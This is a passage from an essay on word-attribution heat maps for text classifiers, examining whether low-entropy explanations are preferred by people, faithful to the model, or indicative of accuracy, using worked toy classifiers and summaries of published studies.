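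In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used lists of weighted concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa", to explain a classifier that recognises scenes in photographs. Longer lists could account for more of the classifier's decisions. The researchers showed 125 people charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the classifier's output, and asked which explanation they preferred.

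Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for the simplest option. Some participants wanted as few concepts as possible, and others wanted the most accurate explanation. One looked for the point at which extra concepts no longer improved accuracy much.

The popular options may have had an advantage because they were more familiar. Before choosing, participants had worked through ten images with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or with example images, but nobody had practised with 4 or 64 concepts. Even so, these participants could see how much accuracy they would lose with a simpler explanation, and most were willing to accept some complexity for better accuracy. Sinha and colleagues' annotators apparently didn't have this information, so their choices don't show how much accuracy they would have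 given up for a concise heat map.

People's preferences among explanations may also depend on whether they agree with the text classifier. Ramon and colleagues describe a text classification study by Riveiro and Thill (2021), which compared explanations of why the system gave its output with explanations of what would have changed it. The first kind suited people when the output was what they expected, but neither kind seemed appropriate when it was not. The study concerned the format of explanations rather than their length, but it suggests that a user surprised by a label may not be satisfied by a heat map, however many words it highlights.

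### Few causes are not few words

In the experiments with diseases, people have a good reason to favour simpler explanations. Suppose that each disease on Zorg affects 50 of the 750 aliens. An alien then has a 1/15 chance of having one particular disease and a 1/15 × 1/15, or 1/225, chance of having two particular diseases. The single disease is 15 times as likely because each additional disease is another uncommon thing that has to be true.

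This reasoning doesn't apply to a heat map. A doctor doesn't know which diseases the alien has, but everyone can see which words are in the sentence. The heat map only describes how much each word affected the label. "I", "had", "a", "bad" and "day" are all present, so giving weight to all five doesn't require an unlikely coincidence.

A concise heat map also contains as many claims as a broad one, because both assign a weight to every word. If a map puts 0.9 of the weight on "bad" and 0.025 on each of the other four words, the low weight on "day" means that the word had almost no influence, which can be just as wrong as claiming that it had a lot.

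Two made-up classifiers show what makes one of these explanations correct. Both add up a fixed score for each word and label a sentence negative if the total is below zero.

| Classifier | I | had | a | bad | day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses several words | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Uses mostly one word | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −0.05 | −2.0 |

Both classifiers give the sentence the same total and the same label. One of them uses several words, so its correct explanation is broad, with half the weight on "bad" and a fifth on "day". The concise explanation would be wrong for that classifier, however much readers liked it, but it is correct for the other.

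People can't tell from the sentence and the label which classifier produced the result, but they can find out by removing "bad" and running the classifier again. The total rises to −1.0 for the classifier that uses several words and to −0.2 for the other. Because the classifier is available to run, they don't need to guess from the simplicity of the explanation.

Simplicity can still be defended as a sign of accuracy in three ways. First, readers may treat a heat map as a list of words that mattered. The claim that "bad" mattered is at least as probable as the claim that both "bad" and "day" mattered, so the shorter list is safer. But it is safer only because it contains fewer claims, and an empty list would be even safer. Readers can't learn from the shorter list whether "day" mattered.

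A more technical defence of simpler explanations is that complex hypotheses can fit random noise in the data and then predict new cases poorly, as Lombrozo notes. Some attribution methods estimate their weights from a limited sample of altered texts, so a few small weights may be noise, and removing them could make the explanation more accurate. But researchers can also reduce this noise by running the classifier on more altered texts, and any small weight that remains probably reflects something the classifier does.

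The best defence of preferring simpler explanations relies on knowledge of how classifiers work. If tests had shown that most sentiment classifiers react mainly to one or two words in short film reviews, a concise explanation would be a reasonable first guess for a new classifier of that kind. The same guess might fail for a classifier that compares two sentences.

The number of shaded words may not match how people count causes. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), Pacer and Lombrozo found that people count only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. Suppose that Billy is tired because of insomnia and has lost weight because of a poor appetite. Adding that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite makes the explanation simpler by this measure, even though it now names three causes instead of two, because only the depression is left unexplained.

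Readers might similarly see "no more problems" as one reason for a positive label, although attribution entropy counts its three words separately.

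## Does the simpler explanation describe the model more faithfully?

Anyone who can run the classifier can check a heat map by removing words from the text and seeing how the prediction changes. Most measures of faithfulness quantify this check. On these measures, a concise explanation can score almost perfectly or very badly, and how much faithfulness an explanation loses when it is simplified depends on the measure.

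### How the measures work

Bhatt and colleagues define faithfulness as a correlation. Decide how many words to remove at a time, and let S be any set of that many words from the text x. For each set, add up the weights of its words. Then replace those words with a neutral baseline and record how far the classifier's output f falls. The score compares the two quantities across all the sets:

faithfulness = corr( sum of wᵢ over the words in S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

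A score of 1 means that words matter in exact proportion to their weights. A score near 0 means that the weights don't predict the effect of removing words, and a negative score means that words with more weight tend to matter less. A long text has too many sets of words to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues use a random sample.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order of the words. Take the k words with the largest weights, and let f be the probability of the label that the classifier chose. Then

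comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top k words alone)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the important words should change the model's output, and low on sufficiency, despite the name, because those words alone should be enough to keep the output about the same. Sun and colleagues use a coarser version that counts how often the label changes, averaged over several values of k.

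A concise explanation can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative if it contains "dull" or "tedious", and 0.1 if it contains neither. For the review "a dull, tedious film", an explanation that puts all its weight on "dull" has perfect sufficiency, since "dull" alone keeps the probability at 0.9. But its comprehensiveness is zero, since the probability stays at 0.9 when "dull" is removed and "tedious" remains. An explanation that divides the weight between the two words has the same sufficiency when both are kept, and a comprehensiveness of 0.8, since removing both lowers the probability to 0.1.

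Sun and colleagues argue that not every application needs comprehensiveness, because users prefer simpler explanations with fewer causes. That is reasonable if the reader only wants to know why the label was possible. But such an explanation would mislead a reviewer who deletes "dull" and expects the label to change.

### Texts the classifier has never seen

All these measures run the classifier on text with words removed. "I had a day" is almost normal English, but testing sufficiency may leave only the word "bad", whereas developers train sentiment classifiers on whole sentences. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, raise this problem for methods such as LIME and SHAP. The altered inputs differ from the training data, and some could never occur, so the classifier's good record on normal inputs is weak evidence of how it will treat them. The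 same objection applies to the measures of faithfulness. A large drop in the output may mean that the missing word was important, or only that the classifier behaves strangely when words are missing.

The choice of baseline can change which method looks best. Bhatt and colleagues tested six attribution methods on intensive-care records, replacing 20 features at a time. When they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients was the most faithful (0.68) and plain gradients the least (0.28), but when they used each feature's average value instead, plain gradients came first (0.63).

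Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *Explaining by Removing* that the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average the model's output over the values a missing feature could take, given the other features. For "I had a … day", this would mean filling the gap with "good", "long", "bad" and so on, each as often as it occurs in such sentences. The classifier would then receive only plausible texts. But the result would compare "bad" with a typical adjective rather than with no adjective, and the method requires a good model of which words are likely.

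Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) offer a milder test in *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers. They cite evidence that removing whole words gives inaccurate scores, so they use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly blank out some of the numbers that represent a word. The classifier then receives a weakened word instead of a gap, but this input is still unlike real text.

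Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, work by simulating the removal of features. A faithfulness test that removes words may favour these methods because they use almost the same operation.

### Equal entropy, unequal faithfulness

A made-up classifier that sums a fixed effect for each word avoids these practical problems because its workings are known. Suppose its effects for "I had a bad day" equal the weights in explanation A: 0.1 each for "I", "had" and "a", 0.5 for "bad" and 0.2 for "day". Removing a word then lowers the negative score by exactly that word's effect.

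Explanation A then has a faithfulness of 1.00. Explanation B gives 0.9 to "bad" and 0.025 to each other word. To find its correlation, subtract the average of 0.2 from each list:

- true effects: −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3, 0
- weights in B: −0.175, −0.175, −0.175, 0.7, −0.175

Multiplying the pairs and adding the products gives 0.2625. Dividing by the square root of 0.12 × 0.6125, the sums of squares of the two lists, gives 0.97. Explanation C has the same weights as B but gives the 0.9 to "I", and its correlation is −0.32. (Removing two or three words at a time gives the same correlations, provided that one tries every set and the effects simply add up.)

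The table also gives three other scores for each explanation. The absolute error is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights and the true effects. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency cover only the top word and use the classifier's score instead of a probability.

| Explanation | Entropy (bits) | Correlation | Absolute error | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
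| A: half the weight on "bad" | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A with squared weights | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: 0.9 on "bad" | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: 0.9 on "I" | 0.67 | −0.32 | 1.60 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Even spread | 2.32 | undefined | 0.60 | 0.2 on average | 0.8 on average |

B and C are equally simple, but by the correlation, B is nearly perfect and C is worse than an uninformative explanation. Moving the shares to different words doesn't change the entropy, but it changes which words the explanation presents as important to the classifier.

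An explanation could put 0.9 on any of five words. The correlation between its weights and the words' effects is 0.97 if it chooses "bad", zero if it chooses "day" and −0.32 for each of the other three, which averages to zero. For any uneven set of weights and any uneven set of effects, the correlation averaged over every order of the weights is zero. This includes broad explanations such as A, where shuffling the weights gives correlations from 1.00 down to −0.42.

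So low entropy doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. But attribution methods don't place their weights at random, so a method that usually finds the right word might well be more faithful when it concentrates its weight. Only measurements on real classifiers can show whether it is.

### What simplifying costs

The measures in the table disagree about whether B is less faithful than A, and by how much. B's entropy is about two-thirds lower than A's. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top word are the same for both, because the top word is still "bad". The correlation is 0.03 lower for B. B's absolute error is so much higher that B does worse than the even spread, which does not single out any word.

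A high correlation is easy to get because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Any explanation that gives "bad" more than a fifth of the weight and divides the rest equally has the same correlation of 0.97. That includes one with all its weight on "bad" (an entropy of zero) and one with only 0.3 on "bad" (an entropy of 2.28 bits). Bhatt and colleagues' measure gives both the same score, although readers would see very different heat maps.

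The right measure depends on what the reader wants to know. B correctly identifies the most important word, but a reader who takes its weights literally would expect removing "bad" to lower the score by 90%, when it lowers it by 50%.

B looks worse when the classifier relies on the words more evenly. If the true effects, in word order, were 0.25, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, B's correlation would fall to 0.71 and its absolute error would rise to 1.20. B gives almost no weight to "I", even though "I" has nearly as much influence as "bad", so a correlation of 0.71 may make B look more faithful than it is.

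Broad explanations can be wrong in the same way. If the classifier's true effects equal the weights in B, B is perfectly faithful, while A has a correlation of 0.97 and an absolute error of 0.80. If the classifier has instead learned to react to "I", C is perfectly faithful and B's correlation is −0.25.

### Evidence from real classifiers

Researchers have compared attribution methods on real classifiers, but mostly to study how faithfulness relates to plausibility rather than to simplicity. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) tested six methods on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, using film reviews, requests to a voice assistant and newsgroup posts. They measured plausibility by comparing each method's ranking of the words with a ranking by GPT-4, which had access to the text and the label but not to the classifier's workings.

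They also scored GPT-4's ranking for faithfulness, as if it were an attribution method. The table shows the results for BERT on 89 newsgroup posts.

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Raw attention | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input × gradient | 0.27 | 0.56 |
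| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.68 |

GPT-4 guessed the important words without access to the classifier, and its guesses described the classifier better than four methods that did have access. So a plausible explanation can also be fairly faithful when the classifier is good and the task is easy. Shapley values (the quantity that SHAP estimates) and LIME scored highest, but both work by removing words, which is also how Lu and Ma measured faithfulness. Part of the two methods' lead may therefore come from the choice of measure.

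The negative sufficiency for Shapley values means that BERT was slightly more confident when given only the top words than when given the whole post, probably because some of the discarded words counted against the label. A good score can therefore come from a text that is more one-sided than anything a person would write.

Lu and Ma conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can go together. As evidence, they report that on the film reviews and voice requests, the four words ranked highest by Shapley values and LIME overlapped with GPT-4's top four by more than 60%. But those texts averaged only 7.4 to 8.9 words, so two random choices of four words would already overlap by about 45% to 54%. Over the full rankings, the methods and GPT-4 agreed only weakly.

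The study also uses GPT-4 in place of people. Lu and Ma compared it with one researcher on 74 to 86 texts for each combination of model and task, and found rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.86. The agreement is good, but it is with only one person, and different people often mark different words. The study doesn't measure complexity.

Sun and colleagues measured complexity, along with comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations. They trained BERT and BART to decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and to check claims against evidence (FEVER). They don't report how entropy relates to faithfulness, but their results allow a rough comparison of Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients as ways of weighting words.

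The most comprehensive of the three methods was attention for BERT and Shapley values for BART. In both cases, that method also had the lowest entropy. The table gives entropy in nats, calculated from only the highest-ranked words, and agreement with human annotations as average precision.

| Classifier and task | Most comprehensive method | Its entropy (other two methods) | Its agreement with people (other two) | Agreement of random words |
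|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | Attention | 1.64 (1.91, 2.08) | 78% (71%, 76%) | 76% |
| BERT, FEVER | Attention | 2.22 (2.57, 2.76) | 57% (61%, 58%) | 63% |
| BART, SNLI | Shapley values | 1.86 (1.94, 1.95) | 66% (70%, 74%) | 73% |
| BART, FEVER | Shapley values | 2.82 (3.19, 3.07) | 59% (58%, 52%) | 61% |

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that simpler explanations might be more faithful, but it is weak. For each model, the same method came first on both tasks, so the four matches count as only two independent ones. With three methods to choose from, two matches would happen by chance one time in nine. The differences in entropy for BART on SNLI are also very small.

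The most comprehensive method had the highest agreement with people in two rows and the lowest in the other two. Random words did about as well as any method, or better. So on these tasks, the explanation that best describes the classifier doesn't reliably mark the words people would mark.

Sun and colleagues report a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people, but they base it mainly on a different comparison. They compared word weights with explanations that score pairs of phrases, one from each text. The phrase pairs matched human annotations better but were less comprehensive. Sun and colleagues suggest that whole phrases include words that make the explanation coherent but don't affect the classifier's output. Phrase pairs also had the best sufficiency in 7 of 12 cases, but that result is harder to rely on because higher values are better under the paper's formula,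 while lower values are better according to its chart captions.

Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods on full film reviews, using a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the text with its activity on a reference input, was the most faithful overall. Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP matched human rationales best. The simplest explanations were therefore not the most faithful, contrary to the pattern in Sun and colleagues' results.

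SHAP also wasn't the most faithful method in this study, although Shapley values were in Lu and Ma's. The soft measures may explain the difference, but the two studies also differed in their texts, classifiers and exact methods.

Research on image classifiers shows more clearly that an easy-to-read explanation can be unfaithful. According to the survey by Subhash and colleagues, guided backpropagation produces clean, readable pictures, but they hardly change when researchers retrain the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. An explanation that looks the same whether the labels are real or shuffled can't be describing what the classifier has learned. Plain gradients look messier but do change when the labels are shuffled. The survey also describes cases where smoothing an explanation made it less faithful, though other work found conditions where smoothing makes it more faithful.

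All these studies compare averages for whole methods. A method could have a low average entropy and a high average faithfulness even if its simplest explanations were its least faithful. A better test would be to compare several explanations for the same text and classifier, and see whether the one with the lowest entropy is usually the most faithful.

### Do people choose the more faithful explanation?

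None of these studies had people choose between concise and broad explanations. The 20 participants in the study by Dhaini and colleagues rated the toolkit, not the heat maps. The poster by Sinha and colleagues does report what annotators chose, but not how faithful the explanations were.

It is tempting to join the two kinds of evidence: people lean towards concise explanations, so if concise explanations are more faithful, people lean towards faithful ones. That doesn't follow. If concision has a correlation r₁ with people's preference and r₂ with faithfulness, the correlation between preference and faithfulness can lie anywhere between

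r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The poster's correlation between conciseness and appropriateness is 0.29. Even if conciseness had a correlation of 0.5 with faithfulness, which nothing above establishes, the correlation between appropriateness and faithfulness could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.97, so people might like concise explanations mainly when the explanations are wrong.

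The two heat maps in each of the poster's pairs may also have described different classifiers. In that case, both could be perfectly faithful, and people's choices between them would be no evidence about faithfulness. A direct test would have to show people two explanations of the same decision by the same classifier, measure how faithful each one is, and report how often people chose the more faithful one.

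There is no reason to expect people to judge faithfulness well from the heat map alone. Sun and colleagues note that people can't judge whether an explanation reflects a model's internal reasoning, and warn that an unfaithful explanation can hide the model's flaws. Dhaini and colleagues' classifier mislabeled a review that reads "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". If the classifier relied mainly on "masterpiece", a faithful heat map would highlight that word, and many readers would reject the heat map because it misses the point of the sentence.

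Subhash and colleagues therefore argue that plausibility shouldn't count as a property of explanations. A faithful explanation that looks implausible is useful because it exposes a problem with the model. This argument is convincing for someone checking a classifier, but an explanation that readers dismiss won't help them even if it is faithful.

### Lowering the entropy by combining explanations

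Bhatt and colleagues devised two procedures that combine several explanations of the same decision into a simpler one. They wanted the combined explanation to draw on all the originals and have an entropy no higher than that of any of them.

The first method resembles gradient descent, a standard way of finding a minimum in small steps. It moves from each explanation towards the average of all the explanations, one weight at a time, as long as the entropy falls. It also moves from the average towards each explanation in the same way. The result is the simplest point it reaches.

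The other procedure, region shrinking, takes each pair of explanations and considers every mixture of the two, from all of one to all of the other. It keeps the lowest-entropy mixture from each pair, repeats the process with the mixtures it kept, and finally returns the simplest.

Bhatt and colleagues show the results for one image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The entropies are in nats, and the last column gives the number of equally weighted pixels that would have the same entropy.

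| Explanation | Entropy (nats) | Equivalent number of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest single method (DeepLIFT) | 3.688 | 40 |
| Gradient-descent style | 3.575 | 36 |
| Region shrinking | 3.208 | 25 |

One image can't show how well the procedures work in general, and Bhatt and colleagues don't report how faithful the simpler explanations of this digit were. They treat each criterion separately and leave how the criteria interact to later work.

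Region shrinking in particular calls for caution. Because entropy is concave, a mixture of two explanations that agree on the sign of every weight cannot have lower entropy than the simpler one. A mixture can therefore have lower entropy than both only when weights with opposite signs cancel out, which can hide a pixel that both methods gave weight to.

Averaging, by contrast, tends to reduce error. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the distance between the average explanation and the ideal one is at most the average distance of the individual explanations. But simplicity and low error can conflict sharply, as the made-up classifier with the effects in A shows. Suppose one method produces explanation B and another produces the even spread. Their absolute errors are 0.80 and 0.60. Their average gives 0.55 to "bad" and 0.1125 to each other word, and its error is only 0.175. The average is more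 complex, though, with an entropy of 1.89 bits compared with 0.67 for B. Region shrinking would return B unchanged because B is simpler than any mixture of the two, even though B has the largest error of the three.

However, the correlation is 0.97 for both B and the average, so someone who relied on it would conclude that choosing the simpler explanation had not reduced faithfulness.

### Whether to optimise for simplicity

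One response is to avoid optimising explanations for simplicity. If entropy can fall without any gain in accuracy, a method that rewards low entropy may learn to produce simple heat maps regardless of what the classifier does, and the people who see them would find this hard to notice.

But ignoring simplicity has costs too, as readers may not use an explanation that they find hard to take in. Most researchers therefore try to control the trade-off. LIME, for example, chooses its explanation by minimising a total:

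error in imitating the classifier near this text + λ × complexity

The constant λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. If it is too high, the explanation is short but misdescribes the model, and readers can't tell this from the heat map.

A safer approach is to require a minimum level of faithfulness and then simplify the explanation as far as that minimum allows. Effective complexity does this by counting the top words needed to keep the output within a set tolerance. The next table shows how it would work for three additive classifiers that all label "I had a bad day" negative. It gives the share of the negative score that remains after keeping only the most influential words.

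| Words kept | Effects as in A | Mostly one word (effects as in B) | Nearly even effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 92.5% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 90% | 97.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If an explanation must preserve at least 70% of the score, it needs two words for the first classifier, one for the second and three for the last. Such an explanation is short only when the classifier depends on few words. If developers instead limit explanations to one word, readers see "bad" in all three cases and can't tell that the classifiers work differently.

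Wang and colleagues set the limit on the other side. They fix the largest number of features that an explanation may contain, then look for the set z that best preserves the prediction:

maximise EP(z), with at most k features in z

Here EP(z), the expected prediction, is the average output over all ways of filling in the missing features, weighted by how likely each is. Unnatural inputs therefore count for little. A high enough expected prediction also guarantees the same label for most of the likely completions. Suppose the classifier labels a text negative when its output exceeds 0.5, and the expected prediction for some set of words is 0.9. A theorem of Wang and colleagues then implies that the label is negative for more than (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 80%, of the likely completions.

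They contrast this with methods based on formal logic, which require the label to stay the same for every possible completion. For "I had a bad day", the word "bad" wouldn't be enough if the classifier gives "never had a bad day" a different label, so the explanation would have to include more words. Wang and colleagues found that relaxing the guarantee slightly can make explanations simpler. But the method needs a workable model of which inputs are likely, which is harder to build for sentences than for a table with a few columns.

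A fixed size limit doesn't guarantee faithfulness. As the first row of the last table shows, the best single word may preserve 90% of the score or only 30%. Wang and colleagues' method does calculate how well the chosen features preserve the prediction, and software could show that figure beside the explanation. The weakness of a minimum level of faithfulness is that someone has to choose it. With a minimum of 90% instead of 70%, the first and last classifiers would both need four words.

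Researchers can avoid that choice by reporting the whole trade-off. Subhash and colleagues attribute this proposal to Gilpin and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that researchers should judge explanations along the curve from the most faithful to the simplest, not at one point on it. The columns of the table are such curves for the three classifiers. They are more useful to researchers comparing methods than to users, who usually want one heat map. An interface could still let users add words one at a time and see how much of the score each step accounts for.

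Developers can also simplify the classifier instead of the explanation. Subhash and colleagues describe training methods that penalise complex explanations. If these methods succeed, the classifier depends on fewer words, so a concise heat map describes it accurately. LimitedInk goes further by labelling a review from the extract alone, so the explanation includes everything used in the final decision. But the extract doesn't explain why LimitedInk selected those words.

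## What simple explanations say about the model's accuracy and the text's difficulty

Sinha and colleagues found that the worst BERT classifiers they tested had simpler explanations than the best, and that attribution entropy was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about a text. Someone who sees a heat map with a single bright word may therefore be wrong to conclude that the classifier is good because it picked out what mattered, or that the text is clear-cut because one word was enough to settle the label.

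### The worst classifier and the best

For each of four datasets (SST-2, HateXplain, SNLI and MNLI), Sinha and colleagues compared the entropy of the worst classifier's explanations with that of the best classifier's. SNLI and MNLI consist of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

They report each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. A negative d here means the worst classifier had the lower entropy. The last column converts d into a percentage, assuming the entropies follow bell curves with the same spread.

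| Dataset | Cohen's d | How often a random explanation from the worst classifier is simpler than one from the best |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.74 | 70% |
| HateXplain | −0.30 | 58% |
| SNLI | −0.71 | 69% |
| MNLI | −0.58 | 66% |

In a pair of heat maps, one from each SST-2 classifier, the simpler map comes from the more accurate classifier only 30% of the time.

The differences are much too large to result from the choice of texts. But each comparison involves only two classifiers, and any two networks probably differ somewhat in how widely their weights spread. If accuracy had nothing to do with entropy, all four differences would still be in the same direction one time in eight. The chance would be higher if the same two networks came first and last on several datasets, but Sinha and colleagues don't name the networks. Correlating accuracy with average entropy across all 24 classifiers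 would have been a stronger test.

The abstract of *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* calls this a tradeoff between performance and simplicity, which suggests that developers must give up one to get the other. Results from Muscato and colleagues count against that. They trained a single BERT network on HateXplain in several ways, so size was constant, and used its attention weights as the explanation. (Attention weights control how much the network draws on each word when it combines information.) One version had an accuracy of 69.6% and an entropy of 0.009, while another had an accuracy of 70.4% and an entropy of 0.080. With a Portuguese network and comments about Brazilian politicians, the same two training methods gave accuracies of 90.4% and 90.2%, but entropies of 0.004 and 0.192. (These values are so low that the researchers presumably rescaled the entropy.)

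The concise versions came from a method that trains attention to match the words people marked, so their concision comes partly from that training. Other attribution methods might not show the same concision. Still, two classifiers can have about the same accuracy but very different entropies.

### Confidence within one classifier

Sinha and colleagues also correlated entropy with Pr(y), which they do not define. It is most likely the probability that a classifier gives to a label, but it isn't clear which label. Mickus and colleagues, who studied the same BERT models, write p(y | x, θ) for the probability of label y given the text x and the classifier's internal numbers θ, and they mark the correct label with a star. They use a capital Pr for the share of annotators, or of models, that choose a label, but that meaning would fit poorly in an experiment about how well each classifier performs.

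Pr(y) could be the probability of the label the classifier chose, which is its confidence, or the probability of the correct label, which also depends on whether the classifier was right. These are the same when the classifier is right, but when a classifier with two labels is wrong and 95% confident, Pr(y) is 0.95 for the chosen label and 0.05 for the correct one. Sinha and colleagues introduce the experiment as being about performance, which slightly favours the correct label. The choice matters most on HateXplain, where classifiers make many mistakes.

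The table shows the correlations, with the range presumably covering the 24 classifiers.

| Dataset | Mean correlation of entropy with Pr(y) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.21 | −0.14 | 0.47 |
| HateXplain | −0.20 | −0.47 | 0.20 |
| SNLI | −0.24 | −0.42 | −0.07 |
| MNLI | −0.30 | −0.45 | −0.05 |

On the sentence pairs, every classifier's explanations tended to be simpler when it gave the label a higher probability. The same was probably true of most classifiers on HateXplain, but on SST-2, higher probabilities went with more complex explanations on average. All these average relations are weak. Given two predictions by a typical MNLI classifier, the one with the simpler explanation would have the higher probability about 60% of the time.

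On MNLI, the best classifier had the broader explanations, even though simpler explanations go with higher probabilities and better classifiers generally give the correct label a higher probability. Two made-up classifiers show how this can happen.

| Text | Weak classifier: probability of the correct label | Weak classifier: entropy (bits) | Strong classifier: probability of the correct label | Strong classifier: entropy (bits) |
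|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| Hard | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| Average | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 1.9 |

For each classifier, entropy rises steadily as the probability falls, so the correlation is −1. But the strong classifier has a higher probability and a higher entropy on every text, so pooling all six predictions regardless of classifier gives a correlation of +0.58. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

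The table lists an entropy of 1.6 bits for both the weak classifier's least certain prediction and the strong classifier's most certain one. A user who knows only the entropy can't tell these cases apart. Comparing the explanation with others from the same classifier would help a little, at least on tasks like MNLI.

A strong classifier might have broader explanations because it uses more of the text. In "not a bad film", a weak classifier might use only "bad" and get the label wrong, while a strong one also uses "not". The extra word raises the explanation's entropy because the classifier has learned something useful.

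### Size, noise and length

The cause may be the model's size rather than its accuracy. The 24 BERT versions differ in size by a factor of 25, and the worst classifier was probably among the smallest and the best among the largest. A twelve-layer network has more steps in which words can affect one another than a two-layer network, so weight may spread more widely in deeper networks whether or not the extra depth makes them more accurate. Researchers could separate the effects of size and accuracy by training networks of the same size on different amounts of data to vary their accuracy.

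Noise in the weights is another possible cause, and it almost always makes a concise explanation look broader. Explanation B, for example, puts 0.9 on "bad". If noise doubles its four small weights, the entropy rises from 0.67 to 1.05 bits, although the classifier uses the same words as before. Noise in the large networks could therefore have produced the result that Sinha and colleagues found, while noise in the small ones would have worked against it.

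The evidence on which models have noisier explanations is indirect. *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2024) compares simple feature-based models with transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, and reports that word-level explanations of the simple models carry more signal and less noise. This would be consistent with noise increasing with model complexity. But *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) finds more noise-like words with the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo than with newer ones, and interprets them as a sign of incomplete training. Neither result is about small and large versions of BERT.

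Text length could explain the correlations with Pr(y), because those compare different texts. A very short review has a low maximum entropy and may contain little evidence, leaving the classifier unsure. That would produce a positive correlation, as on SST-2. A long pair of sentences has a higher maximum entropy and may be harder to compare, which would produce a negative correlation, as on MNLI. Text length can't explain the gap between the worst and best classifiers if the explanations for both covered the same texts, which is the natural design.

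Sinha and colleagues do not report correcting for length. The formula in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sums the entropy over all the word scores without adjusting for how many there are. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does adjust, dividing by the entropy the scores would have if they were spread evenly.

### Larger models

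In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, with 22 to 304 million parameters. They explained 100 of each model's predictions on each of three datasets: MNLI; e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human highlights; and CoS-e, a set of five-choice commonsense questions that the models had not trained on.

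The measures were comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the top-ranked words) and the overlap between those words and human highlights. The table compares the smallest model with the largest.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Overlap with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.8% → 90.2% | 0.79 → 0.82 | No highlights |
| e-SNLI | 92.0% → 93.2% | 0.73 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.26 |
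| CoS-e | 33.1% → 37.8% | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.23 → 0.23 |

The largest model's explanations scored highest on comprehensiveness in all three datasets. If we treat each model's 100 predictions as a separate sample, only the rise on CoS-e is clearly larger than its margin of error. A more confident model's predicted probability can also fall further when words are removed, so part of the rise may reflect confidence rather than better explanations.

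Heyen and colleagues expected the explanations of better models to overlap more with the words people marked. The overlap didn't increase, so they concluded that LIME's explanations are somewhat unfaithful to how the models work. That is possible, but accuracy on e-SNLI improved by only 1.2 points, so there was little reason to expect a visible change in the overlap. A model can also become more accurate by using words that people wouldn't mark.

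They acknowledge that this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the rise in comprehensiveness, and suspect that the measure is the problem. Pairs labelled neutral scored lower on it than contradictions. If one sentence mentions a man playing a guitar and the other says that he is famous, neither sentence shows whether the other is true, and deleting "famous" probably leaves the pair neutral. The predicted probability then hardly changes, even if LIME ranked the words correctly.

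The study does not report attribution entropy, and its overlap score can't replace it. Heyen and colleagues selected a fixed share of words, 19% on e-SNLI and 26% on CoS-e, to match the average length of the human highlights. So two explanations that rank the words in the same order get the same score, even if one puts 90% of the weight on a single word and the other spreads it widely.

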